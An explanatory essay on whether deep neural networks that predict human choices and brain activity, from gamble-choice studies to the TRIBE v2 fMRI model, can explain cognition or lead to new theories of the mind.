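# Deep neural networks in cognitive science: can models that predict without explaining lead to new theories?

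## What it means to model the mind with a neural network

Cognitive science is the study of how people perceive, remember, learn and decide. For most of the field's history, researchers have written their models by hand as short sets of equations whose parts stand for stated psychological processes, such as the fading of a memory or the weighing of one payoff against another. Many researchers now also use deep neural networks, which are many-layered systems of simple connected units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, example by example, until the network's outputs come close to the ones the researchers want, and nobody decides in advance what each part of the network will stand for.

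*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) traces the idea of modelling the mind with a neural network from the two-layer perceptrons of the late 1950s, through the three-layer "connectionist" models popular from the mid-1980s, to the deeper networks that became dominant in computer vision after 2012. That year, a network called AlexNet won the main photo-labelling contest with an error rate of 16.4 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent for the previous year's winner.

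Neural networks also predict human behaviour well, but it is hard to say what that success means. Research on risky choice provides a clear example. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities. In the simplest theory of such choices, people value a gamble at its expected value, which is the sum of each payoff *x* multiplied by its probability *p*. Expected utility theory replaces *x* with a subjective worth *u(x)*, so that a second thousand dollars can matter less than the first. Prospect theory also adjusts the probabilities, because people tend to give small ones too much weight. With the best curves the team's software could find for these adjustments, expected utility theory predicted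 the gamble most people preferred in 81.41 per cent of problems, and prospect theory in 82.33 per cent. A network without any of these assumptions, which took in every payoff and probability of both gambles at once, reached 84.81 per cent and beat every one of the more than twenty published theories in the comparison.

Yet Peterson and colleagues themselves write that this network "provides limited psychological insight". It did score better than networks that valued each gamble separately, so the value people place on a gamble must depend on the gamble beside it. But nobody could tell from the network how it depends.

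Networks do not always predict better than theories. In the same study, the hand-written theories predicted better when the data were as scarce as in earlier experiments, and the team later built a readable model that came within a percentage point of the network. More recently, Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built a model called CORE from established psychological principles, including forgetting and learning from prediction errors. Across 62 studies, it predicted people's choices better overall than Centaur, a large language model further trained on human choices. But CORE is itself a kind of network, with 452,608 adjustable numbers, and Binz and Schulz concede that its "principles are interpretable, but its computations are not".

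### Units, weights and training

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function (Storrs and Kriegeskorte, 2019, *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*). The result is one number, which goes to the units of the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are called "hidden", and a network is deep if it has more than one of them.

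A made-up network with one hidden layer illustrates the arithmetic. Suppose a person must choose between a sure $3 and a coin flip that pays $8 or nothing. The network's inputs are the prize, 8, and the sure amount, 3. The first hidden unit has weights of 0.5 and −1, so its sum is 0.5 × 8 − 1 × 3 = 1. The second has weights of −0.5 and 1, so its sum is −1. Both units apply the same function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, so they output 1 and 0. The output unit has weights of 1 and −2, so its sum is 1 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 1. It converts this sum, *z*, to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The result is 0.73, so the network predicts a 73 per cent chance that the person takes the coin flip. If the sure amount rises to $5, the hidden units output 0 and 1, and the prediction falls to 12 per cent.

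This network represents the first problem as (1, 0) and the second as (0, 1). A representation is the pattern of unit activity that an input produces, treated as a list of numbers. This network's representations are easy to interpret because the first unit measures how far the coin flip's average payoff exceeds the sure amount, and the second measures how far it falls short. Representations in networks with many layers and thousands of units per layer can seldom be interpreted this way.

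In practice, the weights start as small random numbers, and training changes them. If the person in the example took the sure $3, the right output was 0, but the network produced 0.73. For each weight, the training procedure calculates a slope, which is how fast the error would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation is the standard method for computing these slopes efficiently. With the usual logarithmic measure of error, the slope for the connection from the first hidden unit to the output is 0.73. A step one tenth that size moves the weight from 1 to about 0.93, and this change alone lowers the prediction from 0.73 to about 0.72. Training repeats such steps many times over many examples.

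Researchers training a network must decide which output counts as correct. The coin flip pays $4 on average, a dollar more than the sure thing. A researcher who wants a network that earns money would mark the coin flip as correct, whatever people choose, and so produce a task-trained network. If the aim is to predict people's choices, the researcher would instead mark the sure $3 as correct, because that is what the person took. This produces a behaviour-trained network, like the one Peterson and colleagues used.

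A resemblance to people means different things in task-trained and behaviour-trained networks. If a task-trained network makes human-like errors, it wasn't trained to make them. In an example from the brain, Storrs and Kriegeskorte report that the later layers of a network trained only to categorise photographs predicted a high-level visual area's representations of objects better than any of 27 shallower computer-vision models did. A powerful behaviour-trained network, by contrast, is almost certain to match the behaviour it was trained on. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, call such a success "neither surprising nor necessarily insightful" and ask for tests on other data or other criteria. Many networks combine both kinds of training. Centaur, for example, was trained to predict text long before it was trained on behaviour from psychology experiments.

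### Phenomena, theories, models and tools

People who argue about whether neural networks explain the mind are often talking about different things, which a slot-machine experiment helps to distinguish. In the Horizon Task, a participant plays two machines whose average payouts are unknown. The experimenter picks the machine for the first four plays, and the participant then gets one free choice in a short game or six in a long game. *Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pooled the records of 1,392 participants, covering more than 1.2 million trials. These records are the data. The phenomenon is the regularity, also found in earlier studies, that people's first free choice is more erratic when they have more choices to come.

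A theory is a set of general claims about how a mental capacity works. One theory of the slot-machine phenomenon is that people choose partly at random because a machine that looks worse may turn out to be better, and that finding this out is worth more when many plays are left. The theory alone doesn't predict a number for any particular trial, so a researcher needs a model, which Wichmann and Geirhos define as "a concrete instance of a theory". One theory can have several models. Here, one model could add randomness at the moment of choice, and another could add it earlier, while the person is learning what each machine pays.

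Wichmann and Geirhos also distinguish models from tools. A tool is a means to an end and has no scientific interest of its own. Psychologists routinely use analysis of variance, for example, without supposing that their participants' minds perform it. Neural networks make excellent tools too. The program DeepLabCut uses one to track the posture of animals on video, and nobody treats it as a theory of animals. Wichmann and Geirhos admit that the distinction is blurry, and the same network can be a tool or a model depending on what its users claim about it. Researchers can also easily start treating a tool as a model without noticing. Wichmann and Geirhos cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's observation that scientists tend to turn their tools into theories. For example, the idea that the mind is a statistician followed the spread of statistics in psychology.

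Among models proper, the two authors distinguish mechanistic models, which are meant to capture the causes that lead from input to response, from statistical models, which only have to predict the response correctly. They consider neural networks of human vision "at best" statistical models. Some researchers don't claim even that for their networks. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a method that uses networks only as tools for generating other models that people can read.

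Models of the mind also differ in what they are supposed to get right. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis for a system that processes information. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. In the choice between $3 and the coin flip, the problem might be to find the option that pays more in the long run. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that lead to the answer. A person might multiply payoffs by probabilities, or imagine a few coin flips and go by how they come out. The implementational level concerns the physical machinery, in this case neurons.

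Two systems can agree at one level and differ at the next. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, worry that large pretrained networks may solve the same task as people by quite different steps. Cognitive models mostly make claims about these steps, which belong to the algorithmic level. Ma and Peters hope that networks can connect that level to the implementational one, since networks, like brains, compute with many simple connected parts. But the likeness is loose, and Wichmann and Geirhos advise taking the word "neural" with "more than a grain of salt" because a unit leaves out much of a real neuron's behaviour.

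### Scoring a prediction

Goodness of fit measures how probable a model makes the responses that people gave. The made-up network gave the sure $3 a probability of 0.27, and the natural logarithm of 0.27 is −1.31. If the person had taken the coin flip, the logarithm would have been −0.31. The sum of these logarithms over all choices is the log-likelihood, and higher is better. Many papers flip the sign and report the average per choice. With that convention, lower is better, and a model that always gives both options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.693. A model with more adjustable numbers can nearly always fit better, so some researchers use the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for each one. It equals 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the count of adjustable numbers and ln *L* is the log-likelihood, and lower is better.

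A large network can fit chance patterns in its training examples as well as real regularities, so researchers usually hold some data back and test the network on that. Peterson and colleagues trained on about 9,000 choice problems and tested on about 1,000 others. The choice of held-out data matters a good deal. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained language models of various sizes on the records of 160 experiments. Eight of these models scored within 0.028 of one another on new participants in the same experiments, but the gap between best and worst was 0.244 on 18 new experiments.

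No model can score perfectly, because people are inconsistent. If people who face the same gamble repeatedly take it 70 per cent of the time, the best possible model assigns it a probability of 0.7 and still averages 0.611 on the negative log-likelihood scale. This limit is called the noise ceiling. It is hard to calculate directly when most problems appear only once, so Ma and Peters suggest using a well-trained network as a stand-in. If a cognitive model predicts much worse than the network, it is missing some predictable pattern in people's choices. The network's score is only a lower bound on how much is predictable, because a better network, or one with more information about the participants, might do better still.

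### One task, two kinds of model

The standard cognitive model of the Horizon Task takes the difference between the two machines' average rewards so far, adds an information bonus for the machine the participant knows less about, and divides the total by a noise term. The formula 1/(1 + e^−z) then turns the result, z, into a probability of choosing that machine. Each quantity has a psychological meaning. When Luo and colleagues fitted the model, both the information bonus and the noise were higher in long games. According to the model, then, people seek out the less familiar machine more and choose more randomly when they have more plays ahead.

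The same team trained seven kinds of network on the task. Some took in all the information from a game at once, and others processed the plays in sequence. The networks fitted the data better than the cognitive model, with average negative log-likelihoods between 0.426 and 0.477, compared with 0.543. None of the networks has a parameter that represents curiosity or noise. Ma and Peters estimate that a typical cognitive model has one to ten adjustable parameters, while deep networks have a thousand to a billion.

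The networks achieved those higher scores only in versions that also received the participant's identity. Without it, they predicted 81.1 per cent of choices correctly in short games and 73.1 per cent in long ones, compared with 80.7 and 73.2 per cent for the cognitive model with one set of values for everybody. The networks' extra flexibility therefore barely improved accuracy until they could distinguish between participants.

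Even so, the networks helped to test whether the cognitive model's "noise" was really random or a pattern too complicated for its equation, which the cognitive model could not settle alone. If there were such a pattern, flexible networks should have found it and closed the gap between long and short games. But with identities included, accuracy was still 81.9 per cent in short games and 75.9 per cent in long ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that much of the extra variability really is random, a finding about people that did not require anyone to interpret the networks. The inference is reasonable, though it depends on the networks having come close to the noise ceiling.

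Cichy and Kaiser (2019), in *Deep Neural Networks as Scientific Models*, name three uses for a scientific model: prediction, explanation and exploration. Prediction means saying in advance what people or their brains will do, and explanation means saying why. Exploration means looking for questions, possibilities and hypotheses where no adequate theory exists yet. (Wichmann and Geirhos would call a network used for exploration a tool, but they regard the difference as one of terminology.) Networks often predict well, but researchers disagree about whether they explain anything. The question is whether a network that predicts human thought and behaviour without explaining them can still be a starting point for new theories of the mind.

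## Prediction: what a good fit to people or brains does and does not show

Comparing a network's choices with a person's is fairly easy, but comparing its internal activity with a brain's takes an extra step. A network that labels photographs contains thousands of units, each with an activity level, while an electrode in a monkey's brain records how fast nearby neurons fire. Nobody knows which unit, if any, corresponds to which neuron, so researchers usually use linear regression to find a weighted sum of the units' activity that predicts the recordings at each site.

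### From network units to a predicted neuron

The brain data in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) came from monkeys that looked at 2,560 pictures for a tenth of a second each. Every picture showed a single object pasted at random onto a natural background. Electrodes recorded activity at 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects, and at 88 sites in V4, an earlier area. The researchers averaged the activity between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared, which gave them one number for each site and picture.

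They then run the same pictures through the network and note the activity of every unit in one layer. For each site, they look for a baseline *b* and a set of weights *w* that turn the unit activities *a* into a prediction *ŷ* of the site's response:

*ŷ* = *b* + *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

The network's own connections stay fixed, and only these new weights depend on the brain data. A layer often has more units than there are pictures, so ordinary regression could match the training pictures perfectly even if the units had no real relationship to the brain responses. Ridge regression reduces this risk by choosing the weights that minimise Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² + λΣ*w*², where *y* is the measured response. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights. The researchers use the training data to choose λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

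Suppose a layer has only two units, and the regression for one site gives a baseline of 5 and weights of 10 and −5. The researchers now test it on four held-out pictures:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Predicted response | Measured response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 25 | 30 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 25 | 20 |

Explained variance compares the prediction errors with the errors of a lazy rival that always guesses the average measured response, here 20. The rival's squared errors add up to 200 and the network's to 100, so the network explains 1 − 100/200, or 50 per cent, of the variance. Many papers instead report the correlation between predicted and measured responses, which is 0.71 in this case. (Its square is 0.5.)

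Neurons also respond somewhat differently each time the same picture appears, so the score needs a noise ceiling. Researchers show each picture many times, split the showings into two halves, and check how well the average responses from each half agree. If the agreement implies that 80 per cent of the variance at the made-up site is repeatable, the network's 50 per cent is 62.5 per cent of what any model could explain. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) reports this corrected score. The researchers fitted the weights on 80 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest, repeated this for ten random splits, and took the median over recording sites.

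A model's fit can look much better or worse depending on the scale used to report it. In *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017), a network's predictions for 355 neurons in primary visual cortex had an average correlation of 0.56 with the measured firing rates. A perfect model would have reached 0.851, so the network achieved 66 per cent of the maximum. The same predictions explained 36 per cent of the variance.

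The method has changed little since then. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) applies cross-validated ridge regression to 162 vision models and to recordings from two monkeys that viewed 22,248 photographs.

A high score is an achievement. For neurons in primary visual cortex, a purely linear model's predictions had a correlation of only 0.008 with the measured firing rates. But the score measures only whether some weighted sum of a layer's units can reproduce a site's responses to pictures like those in the test. The regression can give large weights to the helpful units and almost none to the others.

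### The current state of the art

*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026. The model predicts functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) responses across the whole human brain. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. Three existing networks, trained on video, sound and text, convert a film or podcast into lists of numbers. Only the final network, a transformer like those behind large language models, learns from brain data. It combines the lists to predict the fMRI signal at each point of the brain.

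The team trained TRIBE v2 on 451.6 hours of recordings from 25 people, four of whom supplied more than half of the hours. They tested it on another 666.1 hours from 695 people who were not in the training data. The best results came from 176 participants in the Human Connectome Project, whose recordings were the least noisy. For this group, the model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with the group's average response, roughly twice the correlation between the median participant's own recording and that average.

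A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to about 16 per cent of the variance. Doing better than the median participant is less remarkable than it sounds, because a single person's scan contains a lot of noise and a model's prediction does not. Still, a researcher planning an experiment could learn more about the average response from TRIBE v2 than from scanning one volunteer, and d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest using it for pilot studies. TRIBE v2 also beat a linear model given the same inputs, and its accuracy was still rising when the team ran out of training data.

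In the most interesting test, the team went beyond films and podcasts and used the model to simulate classic experiments that locate specialised brain areas by showing people pictures of faces, places, bodies or written words for one second each. TRIBE v2 predicted stronger responses to faces in the fusiform face area, and its predictions also identified the areas known to respond to places, bodies and words. In simulated language experiments, it correctly predicted that whole sentences engage the left hemisphere more than lists of words do. Isolated pictures on an eight-second cycle are very unlike a film, so these results are better evidence of generalisation than a good score on another film would be.

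However, these experiments cover only some of what neuroscientists know. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that the original evaluation left out three of the best-replicated findings about the sensory areas: neighbouring parts of early visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, primary auditory cortex has a similar map for pitch, and an area called MT+ responds to motion. The visual map is the biggest concern, because the model receives video features averaged over the whole image, which discards much of the information about where things are.

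TRIBE v2 also learned from brain recordings, much as a behaviour-trained network learns from choices, so its output's resemblance to brain activity is weak evidence about how brains produce that activity. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that such models do not directly explain how receptors, the balance of excitation and inhibition, or the brain's wiring generate the activity the models predict.

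### Two clocks and a fallacy

It is still tempting to think that a network which predicts the brain well must work somewhat as the brain does. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, collected statements of this kind from published papers and wrote out the reasoning behind them:

1. If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then the model does what humans do.
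2. This model correlates with human behaviour or brain data.
3. Therefore, this model does what humans do.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts 1 and 2 has to accept 3. But Guest and Martin think that premise 1 is false, and that researchers' own conduct shows they don't believe it. If it were true, a model that failed to do what humans do could not correlate with human data, yet some networks fail in this way and still correlate. For example, changing the pixels of a panda photograph too slightly for people to notice can make a network classify the panda as a gibbon. Researchers who see this usually say that the network needs different training or an extra mechanism. They do not conclude that it never correlated with human data, since it plainly did. So they treat the network's successes as evidence that it is like us, but treat its failures only as reasons to adjust it.

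According to Guest and Martin, premise 1 has the relation backwards. It is reasonable to say that if a model does what people do, then it correlates with human data. But concluding that a model does what people do because it correlates with human data is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Similarly, rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed the street.

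Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and show the same time. One contains cogs, and the other contains a microchip. Either clock predicts the other's display perfectly, but someone who opened the digital clock to learn what was inside the clockwork one would get an entirely false idea. Quite different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, which philosophers call multiple realisability.

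Is this fair to the researchers? Probably few of them would defend premise 1 as a strict rule, and Guest and Martin themselves say that nobody explicitly believes it about something as complex as the brain. A more charitable reading is that a good prediction is evidence for a shared mechanism, even though it isn't proof. How strong the evidence is then depends on a ratio:

P(good prediction | same mechanism) / P(good prediction | different mechanism)

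Multiplying the prior odds that the mechanisms are the same by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the prediction. If somebody has set two working clocks correctly, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and any number of matching displays does not change the odds. Leaving both clocks untouched for a month would be much more informative, because the clockwork one would run down.

So even on the charitable reading, the inference is justified only where a network with the wrong mechanism would probably have failed the test. Guest and Martin's argument doesn't establish how often that is true for networks and brains. It depends on the stimuli, and much of the dispute about networks as models of vision is about whether the stimuli used would reveal a wrong mechanism.

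### Photographs or experiments

*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2023 alongside many replies from other researchers. Bowers and colleagues object that the usual benchmarks are collections of images that don't vary one feature while keeping the others fixed. In ordinary photographs, an object's features usually occur together, so a cat's outline appears with a cat's fur. A network that relies on fur and a person who relies on outline will therefore give the same answer nearly every time, and researchers can't distinguish them using a benchmark made of such photographs.

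Psychologists have spent decades designing experiments that separate such features. Bowers and colleagues compared networks with the results of those experiments and concluded that networks "account for almost no results from psychological research".

One of their examples comes from a 2019 study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who made images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people named the shape about 96 per cent of the time, while a standard network trained on a large collection of photographs did so about 22 per cent of the time.

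Another example is an effect called uncrowding. A viewer sees two short vertical lines, one above the other and slightly out of line, and has to say whether the lower one is shifted to the left or the right. Drawing a square around the lines makes this harder, but adding a row of squares on either side makes it easier again, apparently because people group the squares together and see the lines as separate. Adrien Doerig and colleagues found in 2020 that standard networks, in which information flows only forwards from layer to layer, do not show this improvement.

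Tal Golan and colleagues replied in the same journal with a paper whose title describes deep neural networks as "a language for expressing computational hypotheses" and not as one hypothesis. They argue that a failed experiment counts against a particular network, with its wiring and training, and not against neural networks in general. They also point out an advantage that networks have over most psychological theories of vision. A network takes in an actual image and does the task, so researchers can test it on both photographs and laboratory stimuli. A verbal theory about grouping makes no prediction for an arbitrary image until someone turns it into a working model. Golan and colleagues therefore see the failures that Bowers and colleagues list as what drives the research forward.

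Studies already in print gave this reply some support on both examples. In the same 2019 paper, Geirhos and colleagues retrained their network on images whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped. Its rate of shape choices rose from 22 to about 81 per cent, which suggests that the preference for texture came largely from the training images and not from the network's design. For uncrowding, Doerig and others showed in 2020 that a capsule network, which has a different design, reproduces the effect. Capsule networks have a built-in process for grouping parts into wholes, and psychologists had explained uncrowding by roughly this kind of grouping.

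But if networks are a language, they can't be right or wrong about the mind, so a high benchmark score can't be evidence for "neural networks" as a theory of vision either. It can only support a specific hypothesis that someone has expressed in a network, and often there isn't one. The capsule network did express one, because its designers could say which part of it was supposed to matter and why. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that a vision network with 22 billion adjustable numbers classified images by shape rather than texture 87 per cent of the time. This is close to the human figure and shows that the preference for texture isn't a fixed limit of networks. But the improvement came from a very large model and a great deal of data, not from an idea about human vision, so psychologists learned much less from it than from the capsule network about why people rely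 on shape.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want networks to be tested in controlled experiments, and Golan and colleagues say that an ideal model would account for those as well as for responses to natural images. They disagree mainly about how to interpret the results so far. Bowers and colleagues think the field has been rewarding the wrong thing, while Golan and colleagues think a young research programme is making normal progress. Benchmark scores can't settle this disagreement, because both sides accept them.

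### Tests that separate good predictors

If photographs don't distinguish between models, researchers can make images that do. In a 2026 interview for Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of Golan's co-authors, said that his group and others use AI methods to design synthetic images for which competing models make different predictions. They then show the images to people or animals to see which model's predictions come closest to the actual responses. He also noted that some models that succeed at a task may do so in ways entirely unlike the brain's.

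Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) compares leading models that had appeared to predict neural activity equally well. The researchers used each model to generate images meant to precisely raise or lower neurons' firing, then showed the images to monkeys while recording. The models differed in how well their images controlled the neurons, which was not apparent from their similar prediction scores.

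The usual regression predicts neurons from network units. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Kohitij Kar's group at York University in Toronto also used neurons in the IT cortex of macaques to predict network units (Muzellec and Kar, 2025). The reasoning is that if a model really mirrors the brain, brain activity should also predict what happens inside the model (York University, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, 2026). The test used 1,320 images of things such as bears, elephants, faces, apples and cars.

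The direction of prediction matters. In a hypothetical layer of 100 units, 20 carry the same information as the IT neurons and 80 respond to something the neurons don't. The usual score measures how well the units predict the neurons. The regression gives the 20 useful units large weights and the others weights near zero, so the network gets an excellent score, which can't reveal the other 80 units, however many there are. When the neurons are used to predict the units instead, the predictions are good for the 20 and bad for the 80.

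Muzellec and Kar did find such an asymmetry, with many units that the neurons could not predict well. To check whether the method caused this, they also compared monkeys with each other. Those predictions worked about equally well in both directions, which suggests that the mismatch between networks and brains is real. They call the units that IT neurons can predict "common" and the rest "unique". The common units were also the ones relevant to behaviour. Some of the unique units may have counterparts among the millions of neurons that the electrodes missed, but the comparison between monkeys also relied on limited samples, so the missed neurons are less likely to explain the whole mismatch.

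Despite this result, good prediction and a correct mechanism may still go together. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) takes a similar idea further. Its researchers worked out what kind of conversion they needed to predict one animal's responses from another's, then held networks to the same standard instead of allowing any linear regression. They conclude that there is "no inherent tradeoff" between predicting the brain well and modelling its mechanisms accurately. Their evidence favoured networks whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex. A stricter comparison can thus identify better candidates among networks that a looser one had rated equally.

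Researchers have found out exactly why one misleading prediction by language models succeeded. The activity of some models trained only on text predicts responses in the auditory cortex of people listening to speech, even in regions that process its basic sounds. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, traces this to a correlation: words with more letters usually have more phonemes, the separate sounds that make up a spoken word. Because the model tracks letters, its activity also predicts the auditory cortex's response to sounds.

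A word with more letters doesn't always have more phonemes. "Through" has seven letters but only three phonemes, whereas "taxi" has four letters and five phonemes. Such words are too rare in a natural story to change the overall pattern, so a regression trained on stories will use letters as a substitute for sounds. Toneva's group confirmed this explanation by finding and disrupting the model's information about word length, after which the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

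Toneva says that her group caught the problem only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. This is worrying for anyone who hopes to use networks where theory is weakest. In TRIBE v2, for instance, text is the best single predictor for large parts of the prefrontal cortex, whose functions are much less settled. If text features predict well there because of a similar coincidence, researchers may not know enough to suspect it.

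She proposes treating trained networks as model organisms, like mice or fruit flies. Biologists find out how a mouse works, intervene on it, and then check which findings carry over to people, without assuming that the mouse is a theory of human disease. This is easier with networks because researchers can record from every unit and switch any of them off. Under her proposal, researchers use prediction scores to choose which networks to study, and most of the work comes afterwards.

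### The debate over foundation models of the brain

These questions have become more pressing as the models have grown. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are investing tens of millions of dollars in training networks on vast amounts of brain data, hoping the networks will keep improving as language models did. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among the groups that released or began building such models in 2026. On 11 November, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault on whether good predictions of brain activity will lead to explanations of how the brain works, and whether researchers must also model the body to understand the brain.

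People who work on these models disagree about the first issue even when the predictions impress them. One model of the mouse's visual cortex needs little extra training to predict the activity of neurons in a new mouse, and it can predict responses to kinds of stimuli absent from its training. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, set out to examine its units one by one, as a physiologist would examine neurons, because they think the "black-box nature" of such models limits their value for understanding the brain, however well they fit. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, likewise warn that predictive success alone doesn't guarantee scientific understanding.

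The best reason for optimism may be that there are fewer possible mechanisms than the clock analogy suggests. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) discusses the hypothesis that networks trained on large and varied data tend to learn the same representations, because only one arrangement fits the world well. If the same constraint applied to brains, a network that had learned enough about the visual world would have to resemble the visual cortex in some respects, and good prediction would be stronger evidence than it is for clocks. Mineault calls convergence "the default", but his post focuses on four gaps between the representations of networks and visual cortex. Even if their representations converged, networks and brains might compute by different steps.

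The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that foundation models of animal brains will give little insight into biology unless they take careful account of the body. The essay describes a video of a dead trout that undulates in a current and then surges upstream towards a rock, as if it were swimming skilfully. The water swirling off the rock moves its flexible body without any neural activity. A network trained on recordings of live fish might learn to produce the same movement by issuing commands for every bend of the body. It could predict the fish's path very well while modelling the brain as the cause of movement that the water and the spine produced.

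## Explanation: what is missing when a model only predicts

A scientific explanation answers a question about why something happens. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, points out that such a question concerns a particular phenomenon and not a whole system. "Explaining the brain" can only be shorthand for explaining many separate things that brains do. An example of a specific enough question is "Why are upside-down faces so hard to recognise?" Turning a picture upside down makes it harder for people to recognise objects, but the effect is much larger for faces. Psychologists call this the face inversion effect, and networks trained to recognise faces show it too.

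A common worry is that such a network only reproduces the effect in people and doesn't explain it. Thompson illustrates this with an example from hearing. To find out what the brain extracts from sounds, researchers might build one model that tracks their frequencies, another that tracks their timing and a third that tracks both together. If the third predicts brain activity best, they have learned something about the brain, because they know what each model represents. A network trained to classify natural sounds may predict brain activity better than all three. But critics call using one "replacing one black box with another", because nobody chose the network's features and researchers then understand neither the brain nor the network.

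Thompson replies that whether a network is a black box depends on the question being asked. Anyone can inspect all its weights and work out exactly which function it computes, so what is still missing depends on what the researchers wanted to know. Philosophers disagree about what a good explanation must contain, and a face network does much better on some of their accounts than on others.

### Parts and their interactions

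Many explanations in biology describe a mechanism. For example, a nerve impulse occurs because channels in the cell's membrane open and let electrically charged atoms flow through. On the causal-mechanistic account, which the philosopher Carl Craver has done much to develop, an explanation identifies the parts responsible for a phenomenon and shows how their interactions produce it. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes a rule that Craver and David Kaplan proposed for explanatory models. The model's variables must correspond to parts, activities or properties of the real mechanism, and the relations between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts.

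A model that explains a phenomenon can leave out a lot of detail, but it can't just describe the phenomenon again in other terms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that knowing a mechanism gives people ways to control the phenomenon that a description does not. For example, a pharmacologist who knows which receptor is involved can look for a drug that blocks it.

For a face network to explain the inversion effect in this sense, someone must specify which of its parts correspond to which parts of the visual system. The most common proposal is that successive layers correspond to successive visual areas. If so, intervening on a layer should have the same kind of effect as intervening on the matching area. Damage to the fusiform face area selectively impairs face recognition, so disabling the corresponding units should impair the network's face recognition but leave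 its object recognition mostly intact.

A 2022 study by Nicholas Sexton and Bradley Love, cited in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* (Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, 2025), provides evidence against the layer-by-layer proposal. Sexton and Love mapped activity from different brain areas onto the layers of a network and checked whether the network could still categorise objects. Even with activity from early visual areas, it could do so only when they mapped the activity onto a late layer. If early layers corresponded to early areas, mapping that activity onto an early layer should have worked.

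Matching individual units to neurons is no safer. Monkeys have patches of cortex that respond strongly to faces, and Farzmahdi and colleagues (2024) list several quite different kinds of model that reproduce at least some of what these patches do. One kind infers the three-dimensional scene that could have produced an image, and another represents the image with as few active units as possible. Face-selective units even appear in untrained networks. Finding them in a network is therefore very weak evidence that it recognises faces as a monkey does.

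### A mechanism in the abstract

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, accept Craver's demand for parts and interactions but think that some networks meet it. They start from the abstractions that neuroscientists already make. An experimenter who averages a neuron's firing over a tenth of a second is treating the exact timing of each impulse as unimportant. And because no two monkeys have matching sets of neurons, any mechanism that all monkeys share for recognising objects can't be defined as a list of particular cells.

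Cao and Yamins therefore propose a modified version of the Kaplan and Craver rule. A researcher first finds a level of description that leaves out most of the biology but is still detailed enough to take in an image and produce a response. The researcher then maps the model onto a brain by the same principles that neuroscientists use to map one animal's brain onto another's. A network that can be mapped this way counts as an instance of the same abstract mechanism as the brain, much as two monkeys' brains are instances of the same mechanism.

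How similar the clockwork and digital clocks in Guest and Martin's argument are depends on the level of description. At a detailed level they have nothing in common, but both contain something that oscillates at a steady rate (a balance wheel or a quartz crystal), something that counts the oscillations, and a display. A person who opened the digital clock and concluded that clocks work by counting regular ticks would also be right about the clockwork one.

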